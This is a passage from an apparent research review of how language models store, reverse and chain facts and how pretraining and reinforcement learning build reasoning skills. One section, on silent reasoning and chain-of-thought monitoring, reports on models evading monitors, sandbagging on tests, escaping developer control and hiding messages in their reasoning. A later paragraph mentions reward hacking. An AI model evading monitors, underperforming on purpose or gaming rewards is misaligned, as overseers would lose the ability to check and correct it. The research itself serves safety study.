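The benefit may depend on the task. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), by Higuchi and colleagues, studies labels using generated grammars like those in Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models*. Each grammar uses one of two sets of rules at each of five levels, which gives 32 possible grammars. A label in front of each string shows which set was used at none, one, three or all five levels. Training with labels helped when a test prompt was long enough for the model to work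 out which grammar it came from, and hurt when the prompt was too short. A model that usually reads the answer from a label presumably gets less practice at inferring it from limited text. The final training phase in Gao and colleagues' method, which omits addresses, may reduce this problem.

### Estimating factual knowledge in production models

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked production models 1,400 questions ranging from common knowledge to very obscure facts, such as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

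Two of the results fit the laboratory findings. First, in mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for the number used per token, as expected if all the experts store facts. Second, newer models scored hardly better than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero, while scores on reasoning tests improved quickly over the same period. A fixed limit per parameter would explain this, but so would Gu and colleagues' threshold, which depends on how frequent a fact is and not on how long training lasts.

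Li also used the scores to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran the analysis. They found that the code replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they offer only as evidence that the method is unreliable. The finding of no improvement over time held in all their checks.

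Li accepted that the method could not yet give reliable sizes for closed models. The revised paper removes 89 questions, no longer penalises wrong answers, and gives a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. The method also underestimates the size of a cautious model that declines to answer.

None of this measures bits per parameter. A sample of questions can't be used to work out how many facts a model knows in total, and outsiders don't know how often each fact appeared in training. The figure of 2 bits per parameter therefore can't yet be tested on production models. Even a direct test on synthetic data would take a lot of compute at that size. A model with 8 billion parameters should hold 16 billion bits, or the attributes of about 340 million people. At roughly 80 tokens per biography, 1,000 exposures to each would take about 27 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many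 as Llama 3 trained on. The figure for 100 exposures, 1 bit per parameter, is much easier to check. Filling a model with 1 billion parameters would take biographies of about 21 million people and 170 billion training tokens, which is feasible for a research run.

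## Comparing, reversing and chaining stored facts

A language model that can state a fact on request may still fail to answer a question that requires one more step. In laboratory studies from 2023 and 2024, models that had to answer without writing intermediate steps could not reliably compare two people's attributes, go from a description back to a name, or chain two facts together. Production models have since become much better at comparing and chaining well-known facts. They still do worse on reversed questions, and facts learned in fine-tuning remain hard for them to use.

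### Classifying and comparing

In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li began with models that had trained on five reworded and reordered biographies of each person, and could therefore state almost everyone's birth date and major. They fine-tuned these models on questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about the others. They asked whether a person was born in an even month, and whether one person's birth month came later in the year than another's. They also gave each of 100 majors an invented "luckiness" score and asked whether one person's major was luckier than another's.

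Some models were trained only on direct answers. For others, half of the training examples included the relevant facts before the answer, such as "October" before "Yes".

| Question | People in fine-tuning | Guessing | No steps in training or test | Steps in training and test | Steps in training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even month? | 10,000 | 50% | 75.9% | 94.2% | 80.3% |
| Even month? | 50,000 | 50% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
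| Later month? | 10,000 | 54.2% | 65.4% | 87.7% | 67.0% |
| Later month? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% | 86.7% |
| Luckier major? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% | 55.0% |

There are only twelve months, so a model that recalled the month and then applied a rule should need very few examples to recognise even months. The models eventually learned to do this without written steps, but they needed tens of thousands of examples. Ranking majors was much harder, and accuracy stayed close to guessing in a larger experiment with 2.5 million training examples. Practice with written steps helped little when the model then had to answer without them.

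The models had trouble using a fact from their parameters before writing it out. Arithmetic was not the obstacle, since GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in its prompt was even without writing down the sum. Some models could not even give a person's birth year on its own, although they could give the full date, in which the year comes last.

GPT-4 had the same trouble comparing stored facts in 2023. It could state celebrities' birth dates correctly 99% of the time, but it was right only 52.3% of the time when comparing the birth dates of two people born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that larger models might not overcome this limit.

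Newer models can largely combine well-known facts without written steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked production models for sums such as an element's atomic number plus the age at which a famous person died. Without written steps, Gemini 3 Pro was right 91.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 85.1%. Adding two recalled numbers is at least as demanding as comparing them. However, the prompts repeated the question or added meaningless filler, which gives a model more computation before it answers. The laboratory finding is partly confirmed, since the effect appeared in GPT-4 but has shrunk a great deal since.

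### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name always first for some people and the description always first for others. The researchers then prompted the model with descriptions and asked for the names.

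The largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name in 96.7% of cases when the description had come first in training, but never when the name had come first. In the second case, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. The failure persisted with other models, other training settings and a larger dataset, and when the training data included facts about other people in both orders. Yet the same kind of model could easily reverse a statement in its prompt.

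Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and 79% of its answers were right. When they gave it the parents it had named correctly and asked for the famous child, it answered only 33% of the questions correctly. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Accuracy on these pairs therefore fell from 100% to 33% when the question was reversed. GPT-4 may have avoided some questions about private individuals, but Llama base models, which are not trained to do so, showed the same pattern.

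Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the reversal curse in models trained from scratch, so fine-tuning alone can't be the cause. Even when a question listed every attribute of a person and asked only for the first name, accuracy was near zero. It improved only when the pretraining text gave some of the attributes before the name.

### Why training strengthens one direction

Suppose a training sentence names *A* and then *B*. Leaving out the words in between, its loss is

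−log *p*(*A*) − log *p*(*B* | *A*).

Training therefore makes *B* more probable after *A*. Nothing in this loss rewards the model for predicting *A* after *B*. In probability theory the two are linked by Bayes' rule,

*p*(*A* | *B*) = *p*(*B* | *A*) × *p*(*A*) / *p*(*B*),

but a network has no built-in procedure for applying the rule to its own stored facts. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each update changes what the network computes when it reads *A*, so that this includes information about *B*, and leaves what it computes for *B* alone.

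If this is right, training that asks for *A* given *B* should remove the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names left intact. The models did far better on reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models trained to fill in hidden words could reverse a fact only if training had made them predict its first entity. Their probes suggested that the network stored the two directions as separate entries. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a diffusion language model, which does not generate text strictly from left to right, showed no reversal curse at any dataset size.

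The reversal curse may depend on how a transformer represents concepts as well as on the direction of prediction. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, avoided the curse with a design that learns to predict internal representations instead of tokens. They did not use reversed data or let the model look ahead in the text.

### Reversed questions in production models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, the models answered a direct question, whose answer was whatever came second in the article, and a reversed question, whose answer was whatever came first. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, supplied 95–98% of the facts when given the original text leading up to them. Without written reasoning, though, they could not consistently answer questions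 on roughly 25–33% of the facts, and they did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones.

In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored these facts but can't always retrieve them. The multiple-choice result fits the one-directional explanation, because the options supply the missing name and the model can check each name in the direction it learned.

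The web states most well-known facts in both orders, so a model can learn each direction separately and answer a reversed question correctly without having learned to reverse facts. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because rare facts appear too seldom to occur in both orders. In an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to reverse newly learned facts, which also suggests that the underlying limit remains. The reversal curse is "partly confirmed" because its cause has good experimental support, but abundant data may hide much of the effect in production models.

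### Chaining facts in a small network

To answer "Who is the mother of X's spouse?", a model has to identify the spouse, who forms the bridge between the two facts, and then recall the spouse's mother. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied how a network learns to do this silently. Their program created a random network of 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts that linked it to other entities. For any entities *h*, *b* and *t* and relations *r*₁ and *r*₂, the rule was

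(*h*, *r*₁, *b*) and (*b*, *r*₂, *t*) together imply (*h*, *r*₁, *r*₂, *t*).

An 8-layer transformer trained on all the single facts and about 7.2 times as many two-step facts, but the two-step facts used only 95% of the single facts.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network had fitted its training data but had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations of the familiar 95% of facts. It approached 100% only after roughly 50 times as much training, a case of grokking. It still scored zero on combinations of the other 5% after 2 million steps.

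A plausible explanation for the delay is that memorising is quicker to learn, but training also favours solutions that need less storage, so the network gradually shifts from memorising two-step facts to performing two lookups. A network that memorises every two-step fact separately has to store 1 + 7.2 = 8.2 facts for each single fact, while one that performs two lookups needs at most two copies of each single fact. When Wang and colleagues raised the ratio of two-step to single facts from 7.2 to 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

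Activation patching showed why the network failed on the held-out facts. The lower layers looked up the first fact, finding the bridge by layer 5, and the upper layers looked up the second. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. Nothing in training pushed the network to make that copy for facts that appeared only on their own. With these facts, it still found the bridge but could not complete the second lookup.

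Wang and colleagues got a different result when they trained the same kind of network to compare entities by attributes such as age. After long training, it could also compare entities that had never appeared in a comparison. It looked up both values at the same time in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough.

The near-random ranking of majors in Part 3.2 seems to conflict with this success, but it may reflect the limits of fine-tuning more than those of transformers. Wang and colleagues' networks practised comparisons throughout their very long training, on attributes with 20 possible values. Allen-Zhu and Li introduced comparisons only after pretraining, used LoRA, and ranked 100 majors.

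If missing copies are the problem, applying the same layers repeatedly should help, because the network could then use one stored copy of a fact at either step. Wang and colleagues found that a network whose layers shared parameters did better on the held-out facts. ALBERT's advantage over BERT on the LEGO puzzles is consistent with this.

### New facts learned apart or together

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied the question in larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on invented facts that formed 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace. For 450 of the chains, the training data included two-step questions so that the models could learn to answer them. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, each in 30 wordings.

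All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they scored no better than chance on the 243 chains. For Qwen and Llama, where the researchers could measure the loss, it was about the same on the correct answers as on randomly shuffled ones.

The same models could combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or both were in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

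Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the facts were stored in the wrong layers. They trained only Llama's lower layers on the first fact of each chain and only its higher layers on the second, but accuracy stayed at chance. Storing facts in the right layers is therefore not enough, and Wang and colleagues' explanation is at best incomplete for these models.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found a more specific cause of failures to chain one new fact with one old fact. Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models stated the new country almost every time, but correctly answered only about 30% of questions that also required an old fact, such as who that country's head of state is. They correctly answered 51–54% of the same questions when they could rely on the original facts.

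Shi examined the model's activations at the end of a phrase like "the country she is a citizen of". In the layers that look up the second fact, these activations were no closer to those for the new country than before fine-tuning. The model had learned to output the country's name without representing the country at the point where the second lookup uses it. In Qwen2.5, replacing these activations with the ones the model computes when it reads the new country's name raised accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions from at most 28% to about 55%.

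The remedy adds a term to the loss during fine-tuning:

‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖².

Here *h* is the list of numbers at the end of the phrase, and *e* is the list that the original model computes for the new country's name. With this term and another that protects similar facts about other people, the three models answered 62–71% of the questions. The bridge in these tests is always something the model had already learned well, so the result does not explain the complete failure with two invented facts.

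### Silent chains in production models

Tests with real facts can make a model look better at chaining facts than it is, because the model may have seen the first and last items of a chain together in training and skipped the middle. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore removed questions where this could have happened.

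Greenblatt avoided the problem by joining unrelated facts, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of such two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% when the question was followed by filler, a list of the numbers from 1 to 300, and 46% and 18% without it. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt needed a workaround to stop Gemini from writing out its reasoning, so there is a small chance that some of its answers relied on hidden reasoning.

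By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could follow longer chains. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on both Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In several, the model had to identify a city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. These prompts differed in how they described the city.

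| City that the airport serves | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. These are rough impressions, because the prompts were few and not chosen systematically. Still, the difference between the models is large, and Astra did not do worse than Sol on any prompt.

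A change in design may have contributed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it passes through some layers more than once. OpenAI's researchers replied that the company had limited this looping. Subramani suspects that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers, the benefit that Wang and colleagues predicted from small networks. Raschka counters in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that looping adds hidden computation much as a larger model would. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing repeated layers with the same number of new ones. Astra and Sol differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test the laboratory explanation yet.

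The failure itself is "partly confirmed". Scale and newer training methods have greatly reduced it for facts that models learn in pretraining, but it remains for longer chains and, at least in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for facts added by ordinary fine-tuning.

### When a model can write out its reasoning

A model can usually get round these limits by writing down each fact before using it, which makes the failures much less important in practice but does not remove them. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, with the largest gains on rare facts and reversed questions. Reversal is harder because the model first has to think of the right name. Wang and colleagues add that models do not write out steps during pretraining, when they absorb most of their knowledge, so a new fact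 does not automatically update everything that follows from it.

The limits matter more to people who monitor models by reading their written reasoning. If a model could not combine even two facts without writing out the steps, any complicated plan would have to appear in its text, where a monitor could catch it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this readability a valuable but possibly fragile opportunity for safety. Balesni and colleagues warned against treating their models' chance-level scores as a guarantee of it, because the same models succeeded when the facts came from pretraining or from a single document.

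Without written reasoning, models can now do much more than recall facts. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete without written reasoning at a 50% success rate. They found that this length had doubled roughly every year and was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. The estimate is uncertain because Astra scored almost perfectly on ten of the existing tests, so the researchers added ten imaginary longer tests and assumed it would score zero on them. Without those, the estimate was 2.5 hours.

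It is also unclear how much silent reasoning a harmful act requires. Subramani guesses that deliberately doing badly on a test might take up to three steps, and that escaping from a developer's control would take many. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing monitors directly, by having models attempt whole tasks while another model reads their reasoning. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of Astra's class could evade OpenAI's monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when instructed to. OpenAI found no sign that these models hid messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. Astra was also less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

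## How pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning build reasoning skills

Small transformers trained on generated school mathematics learn to work out which quantities a problem requires before they write a solution, and they can solve longer problems than any in their training data. Reinforcement learning can extend these skills, but only if the model already has the component skills and sometimes solves the practice problems. Results from larger models mostly support this dependence on earlier training, but they conflict on how much ability reinforcement learning adds.

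### A generator for school mathematics

In Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Tian Ye, Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe iGSM, a generator that imitates a standard set of school mathematics problems. Here is one of its easier problems, slightly reworded:

- Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks.
- Each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks.
- The number of film studios at Central High equals the school daypacks in each dance studio plus the messenger backpacks in each film studio.
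- The number of school daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios.
- How many backpacks does Central High have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, as in Mano, so the solution runs:

film studios at Central High: 17 + 13 = 30, which becomes 7
school daypacks per film studio: 12 + (13 + 7) = 32, which becomes 9
backpacks per film studio: 9 + 13 = 22
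backpacks at Central High: 7 × 22 = 154, which becomes 16

The original also has two sentences about another school, which a good solution ignores. No sentence gives the number of backpacks per film studio, so the model has to learn from other problems that daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks.

The program starts with a dependency graph, which has a point for each quantity and arrows showing which quantities depend on which. A quantity can depend on up to four others, or on a random number. The program writes one sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and chooses what to ask. It then writes a solution that includes only the necessary quantities, each one after those it depends on. The number of operations measures the difficulty. This problem has seven, counting the two given numbers.

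Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on problems of up to 15 operations, or up to 21 in a harder set. The 21-operation problems have more than 90 trillion solution patterns, even ignoring names and numbers. The researchers tested the models only on patterns they had kept out of training, so memorised solutions can't explain the results. The models were almost perfect on problems as long as those in training. They also solved 78–85% of the longest test problems, which had 23 operations in the easier set and 32 in the harder one. In 2024, GPT-4 could not solve problems of more than ten operations, even with worked examples in its prompt.

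### Planning before writing

Suppose a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. Y doesn't depend on E, so calculating E is unnecessary. The iGSM models' correct solutions to ordinary test problems contained practically no unnecessary operations, even when the problems were longer than those in training. The models therefore weren't just calculating everything they could until they reached the answer. Since the first line of a solution already has to be a necessary quantity, the network must identify which quantities it needs before it starts writing.

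The researchers looked for this plan with probes. They gave the model a problem and its question, added the name of one quantity, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer to predict whether the answer required that quantity. They also trained a small change to how the model reads its input, because the added names made the text look different from the training data. Before the model had written any of the solution, the probe was right about 95% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the length of the problem.

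Another probe tested whether the network had computed which quantities depend on which others before it read the question. The probe was about 99% accurate, even for quantities irrelevant to the question. Allen-Zhu and colleagues present this as a skill beyond what the training data demand, since no solution lists these dependencies. That is debatable, because when the question comes last, the solution has to start immediately afterwards, so a network that has already computed the dependencies has less left to do.

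The models' mistakes are better evidence that they use these plans. When the researchers kept a problem but changed the question, the solutions included more unnecessary quantities, averaging about half a quantity per problem in the hardest cases. The probe had wrongly marked 51–84% of these quantities as necessary before the solution began. Activation patching could test the connection more directly. GPT-4 made similar mistakes, such as calculating something irrelevant or starting on a quantity too early, but the researchers could not probe its activations, so the cause may be different.

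### Why depth matters

The number of layers made a large difference on iGSM, though it made little difference to how many facts a network could store. When the question came last, a transformer with 4 layers and 1,920 numbers per token solved 27% of the 32-operation problems. A transformer with 20 layers and 576 numbers per token solved 87%, with about half as many parameters. Most of the benefit came from the first few extra layers, since an 8-layer model of the smaller size already solved 82%.

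Probes at each layer suggest why the network needs depth. To find out what a question requires, it has to trace dependencies backwards, for example from backpacks to film studios to dance studios. Shallow layers could identify quantities one or two steps from the question, and deeper layers could identify more distant ones. Writing out the intermediate steps of the calculation doesn't remove the need to trace backwards, because the network still has to choose which step to write first. A model that also wrote out its backward search would need less depth. The results don't establish a fixed number of layers per step, because one layer may trace more than one step.

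### Learning from corrected mistakes

The iGSM models' most common error was to start on a quantity before working out everything it depends on. Once a model has written "Define Central High's Film Studio as", it can't delete the words. In Part 2.2 (2024), Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that a probe could often detect the mistake at this point. When it did, they sent the model back to the end of the previous sentence to try again, but this raised accuracy on 23-operation problems only from 78% to about 80%. The gain was probably small largely because the probe, though 99% accurate overall, was only about 60% accurate on mistakes the models actually made; a perfect detector helped considerably more.

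Training on corrections worked much better. Before each step in the training solutions, the program inserted a false start with probability *r*, followed by a marker meaning "go back". It could insert several in a row, so the average number of false starts per step was

*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r* / (1 − *r*),

or one per step when *r* is 0.5. All the models pretrained on the same number of tokens, so those trained on corrections saw fewer problems. The table gives their accuracy on 23-operation problems with the question last.

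| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 77.7% |
| False starts and corrections from the beginning, *r* = 0.2 | 91.6% |
| False starts and corrections from the beginning, *r* = 0.5 | 93.6% |
| Correct solutions, then LoRA fine-tuning on corrections | about 79% at best |
| Correct solutions, then full fine-tuning on an equal amount of corrections | 88.3% |
| Later steps used as false starts from the beginning, *r* = 0.2 | 91.0% |
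| Later steps used as false starts from the beginning, *r* = 0.5 | 61.1% |

Training on so many errors did not teach the models to make them often. With *r* = 0.2, four out of five steps still begin correctly, and the wrong beginnings are spread over many quantities, so a correct beginning remains the most probable continuation. Models trained this way went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average. Their solutions were still as short as possible, and the false starts did not need to be excluded from the loss.

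Light fine-tuning with LoRA after pretraining failed to teach models to correct their errors. It barely improved accuracy with its largest settings and reduced it with its smallest. Full fine-tuning worked but used as many tokens as pretraining. Allen-Zhu and colleagues conclude that detecting errors requires little change to the network, while correcting them requires a great deal, and they advise developers to include corrections in the pretraining data.

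Real solutions rarely include false starts, so the last two rows of the table give results for a substitute that is easy to produce. The program takes a step from later in the same solution, presents it as a false start and then gives the correct next step. Some of these false starts are not mistakes, because the later step may already be possible. A moderate number of them helped almost as much as real errors, but too many were very harmful.

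The claim that models must learn correction early cannot yet be tested in production models, because their developers seldom disclose how much corrected work the pretraining data contained. The laboratory comparison covers only supervised training, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning, which lets a model practise on its own mistakes, could add the skill with less data. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a review of research on reinforcement learning, lists backtracking and checking among the behaviours associated with successful training. A base model that already shows these behaviours therefore seems to have an advantage.

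### A laboratory with three training stages

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues controlled the data for each stage separately. Their generator turns dependency graphs into word problems, and can set the same calculation in a zoo or a school. The basic skills, or atomic operations, are single arithmetic steps. A program checks every step of a model's solution against the graph, and counts the solution as correct only if all the steps and the final answer are right.

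The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. To see whether this extended the models' ability, they measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

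pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@128 of 72%. If training raises pass@1 and leaves pass@128 unchanged, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. A rise in pass@128 suggests that the model can now solve problems it almost never solved before.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems were used for training. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's edge of competence, because the base model usually failed but sometimes succeeded. Training in this range also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training only on problems that were too easy or too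 hard did not reliably extend the model's ability.

The training method helps to explain this. It compares several answers to the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. With rewards of 0 or 1, a problem teaches the model nothing if all its answers are right or all are wrong. For six attempts, the number in this laboratory, the chance of a mixture is

1 − *p*⁶ − (1 − *p*)⁶.

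This is 97% when *p* is one half, 6% when *p* is 1%, and 0.6% when *p* is 0.1%. A developer can therefore find useful practice problems by looking for ones the model usually fails on the first try but solves at least once in many tries. As training goes on, harder problems enter this range.

A separate experiment tested how much pretraining a model needs in a new context. The pretraining data included problems with 2 to 20 operations in one context, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in the second, in varying amounts. Every model then practised on both contexts at all levels of difficulty through reinforcement learning. When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the skill did not carry over to it. At 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the second context. On the longer problems, many of their correct solutions also had a different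 structure from those in the first context, so the models were not just reusing old solutions with the nouns changed.

One per cent of this small corpus is about 100 million tokens, while 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be 59 billion. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of examples matters, so developers shouldn't treat 1% as a general threshold. Gu and colleagues found that the frequency threshold for facts fell as models grew, and the same may be true of skills.

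### Dividing compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning

Mid-training on problems of 11 to 14 operations made later reinforcement learning more effective. To compare the two stages fairly, Zhang and colleagues converted the cost of reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of training tokens:

*T* ≈ (5/3) × *N* × *r* × *L*.

Here *N* is the number of problems, *r* is the number of attempts at each problem (six), and *L* is the length allowed for each attempt (2,048 tokens). Each problem therefore uses about as much compute as 20,500 tokens of mid-training. The researchers kept total compute fixed and gave reinforcement learning 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of it.

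On problems of 11 to 14 operations, mid-training alone or with a little reinforcement learning did better than mostly reinforcement learning. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, those of 15 to 20 operations, the best split was 20% mid-training and 80% reinforcement learning, and the combination outperformed reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. A plausible reason is that mid-training shows the model complete solutions, so it starts reinforcement learning with more successes to build on.

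Rewarding only the final answer can teach a model to reach it through invalid steps, a form of reward hacking. The researchers therefore also tried a combined reward,

*R* = *α* × *R*ₒ + (1 − *α*) × *R*ₚ,

where *R*ₒ is 1 for a correct final answer and *R*ₚ measures the share of correct steps. With *α* = 0.2, pass@1 rose by 4–5% on the longer problems, and the solutions contained fewer structural errors. Giving a reward only when every step was right also worked well. In this laboratory the program has the correct graph for every problem. A developer of a production model usually has no such answer key for the steps, and an unreliable checker could itself be open to exploitation.

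### Combining functions the model already knows

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They invented 25 ways of changing a string of letters, such as reordering or filtering it, and gave them meaningless names like "func_16". They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a production model, instead of training a small network.

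In the first stage, the model learned the functions one at a time by rejection fine-tuning, which means training on only its own correct answers. It saw the definitions while writing these answers but not while training on them, so it had to store what each function does. The model then practised combining some of the functions, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the final string, and was tested on combining the others.

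| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training on pairs also raised accuracy with four functions from 1% to about 15%. The skill carried over to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. A model that had learned the basic steps of Countdown but had practised combining only string functions reached 35% on unseen three-step Countdown problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model had often ignored or misunderstood the nesting, but afterwards 55% of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

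Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems did far worse. One difference is that it learns only from correct answers, while reinforcement learning also makes wrong ones less likely. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast in a small transformer trained from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, its performance improved quickly but then levelled off.

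Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included nested functions in computer code, so the model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment had probably learned something about nesting, even though it had never combined these particular functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that such earlier exposure matters. In its experiments on chains of algebra problems, reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part chains to chains of three to five parts, but only if the earlier fine-tuning data had included some two-part chains. Without them, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately.

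*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found the same difficulty with string functions. On chains of four functions, accuracy stayed below 3% after 80 million tokens of reinforcement learning alone. A supervised warm-up on combined functions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget. These results fit the edge-of-competence account, because reinforcement learning has few successes to reinforce when the model almost never completes a chain.

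### Does reinforcement learning add ability in larger models?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) argued that reinforcement learning largely does not give models reasoning abilities that their base models lack. Models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on the first attempt, but the advantage shrank as both received more attempts. Supporters of the opposite view cite ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning that improved performance on generated reasoning tasks the base models handled badly.

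The two sides used different kinds of problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that the sceptical results come mainly from standard mathematics and coding tests, which pretraining covers well, while the larger gains come from tasks that pretraining barely covers. Their own models showed both patterns, depending on problem length. Yuan and colleagues add that a single average over easy and hard questions can hide real gains on the hard ones. This convincingly explains why the studies disagree, but laboratory experiments can't show how much of a production model's improvement is of each kind.

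The dispute is also partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the base model could in principle produce any solution by luck. Training that raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in three matters a great deal to anyone using the model or assessing its risks, even though a theorist may say that the solution was always within the model's range.

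Larger experiments on combining skills have had mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed problems that combined two. Reinforcement learning also rarely produced a new strategy when the familiar ones no longer worked. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on separate skills does not reliably prepare a model to combine them, whereas practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. Both results match Yuan and colleagues' finding that training on single functions was not enough for models to learn to combine them.

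*Composition-RL* (2026) tested the effect of training on combined problems in models with up to 30 billion parameters. It joined existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. It used reinforcement learning to train some models on ordinary problems and others on joined pairs, then tested them on chains of three.

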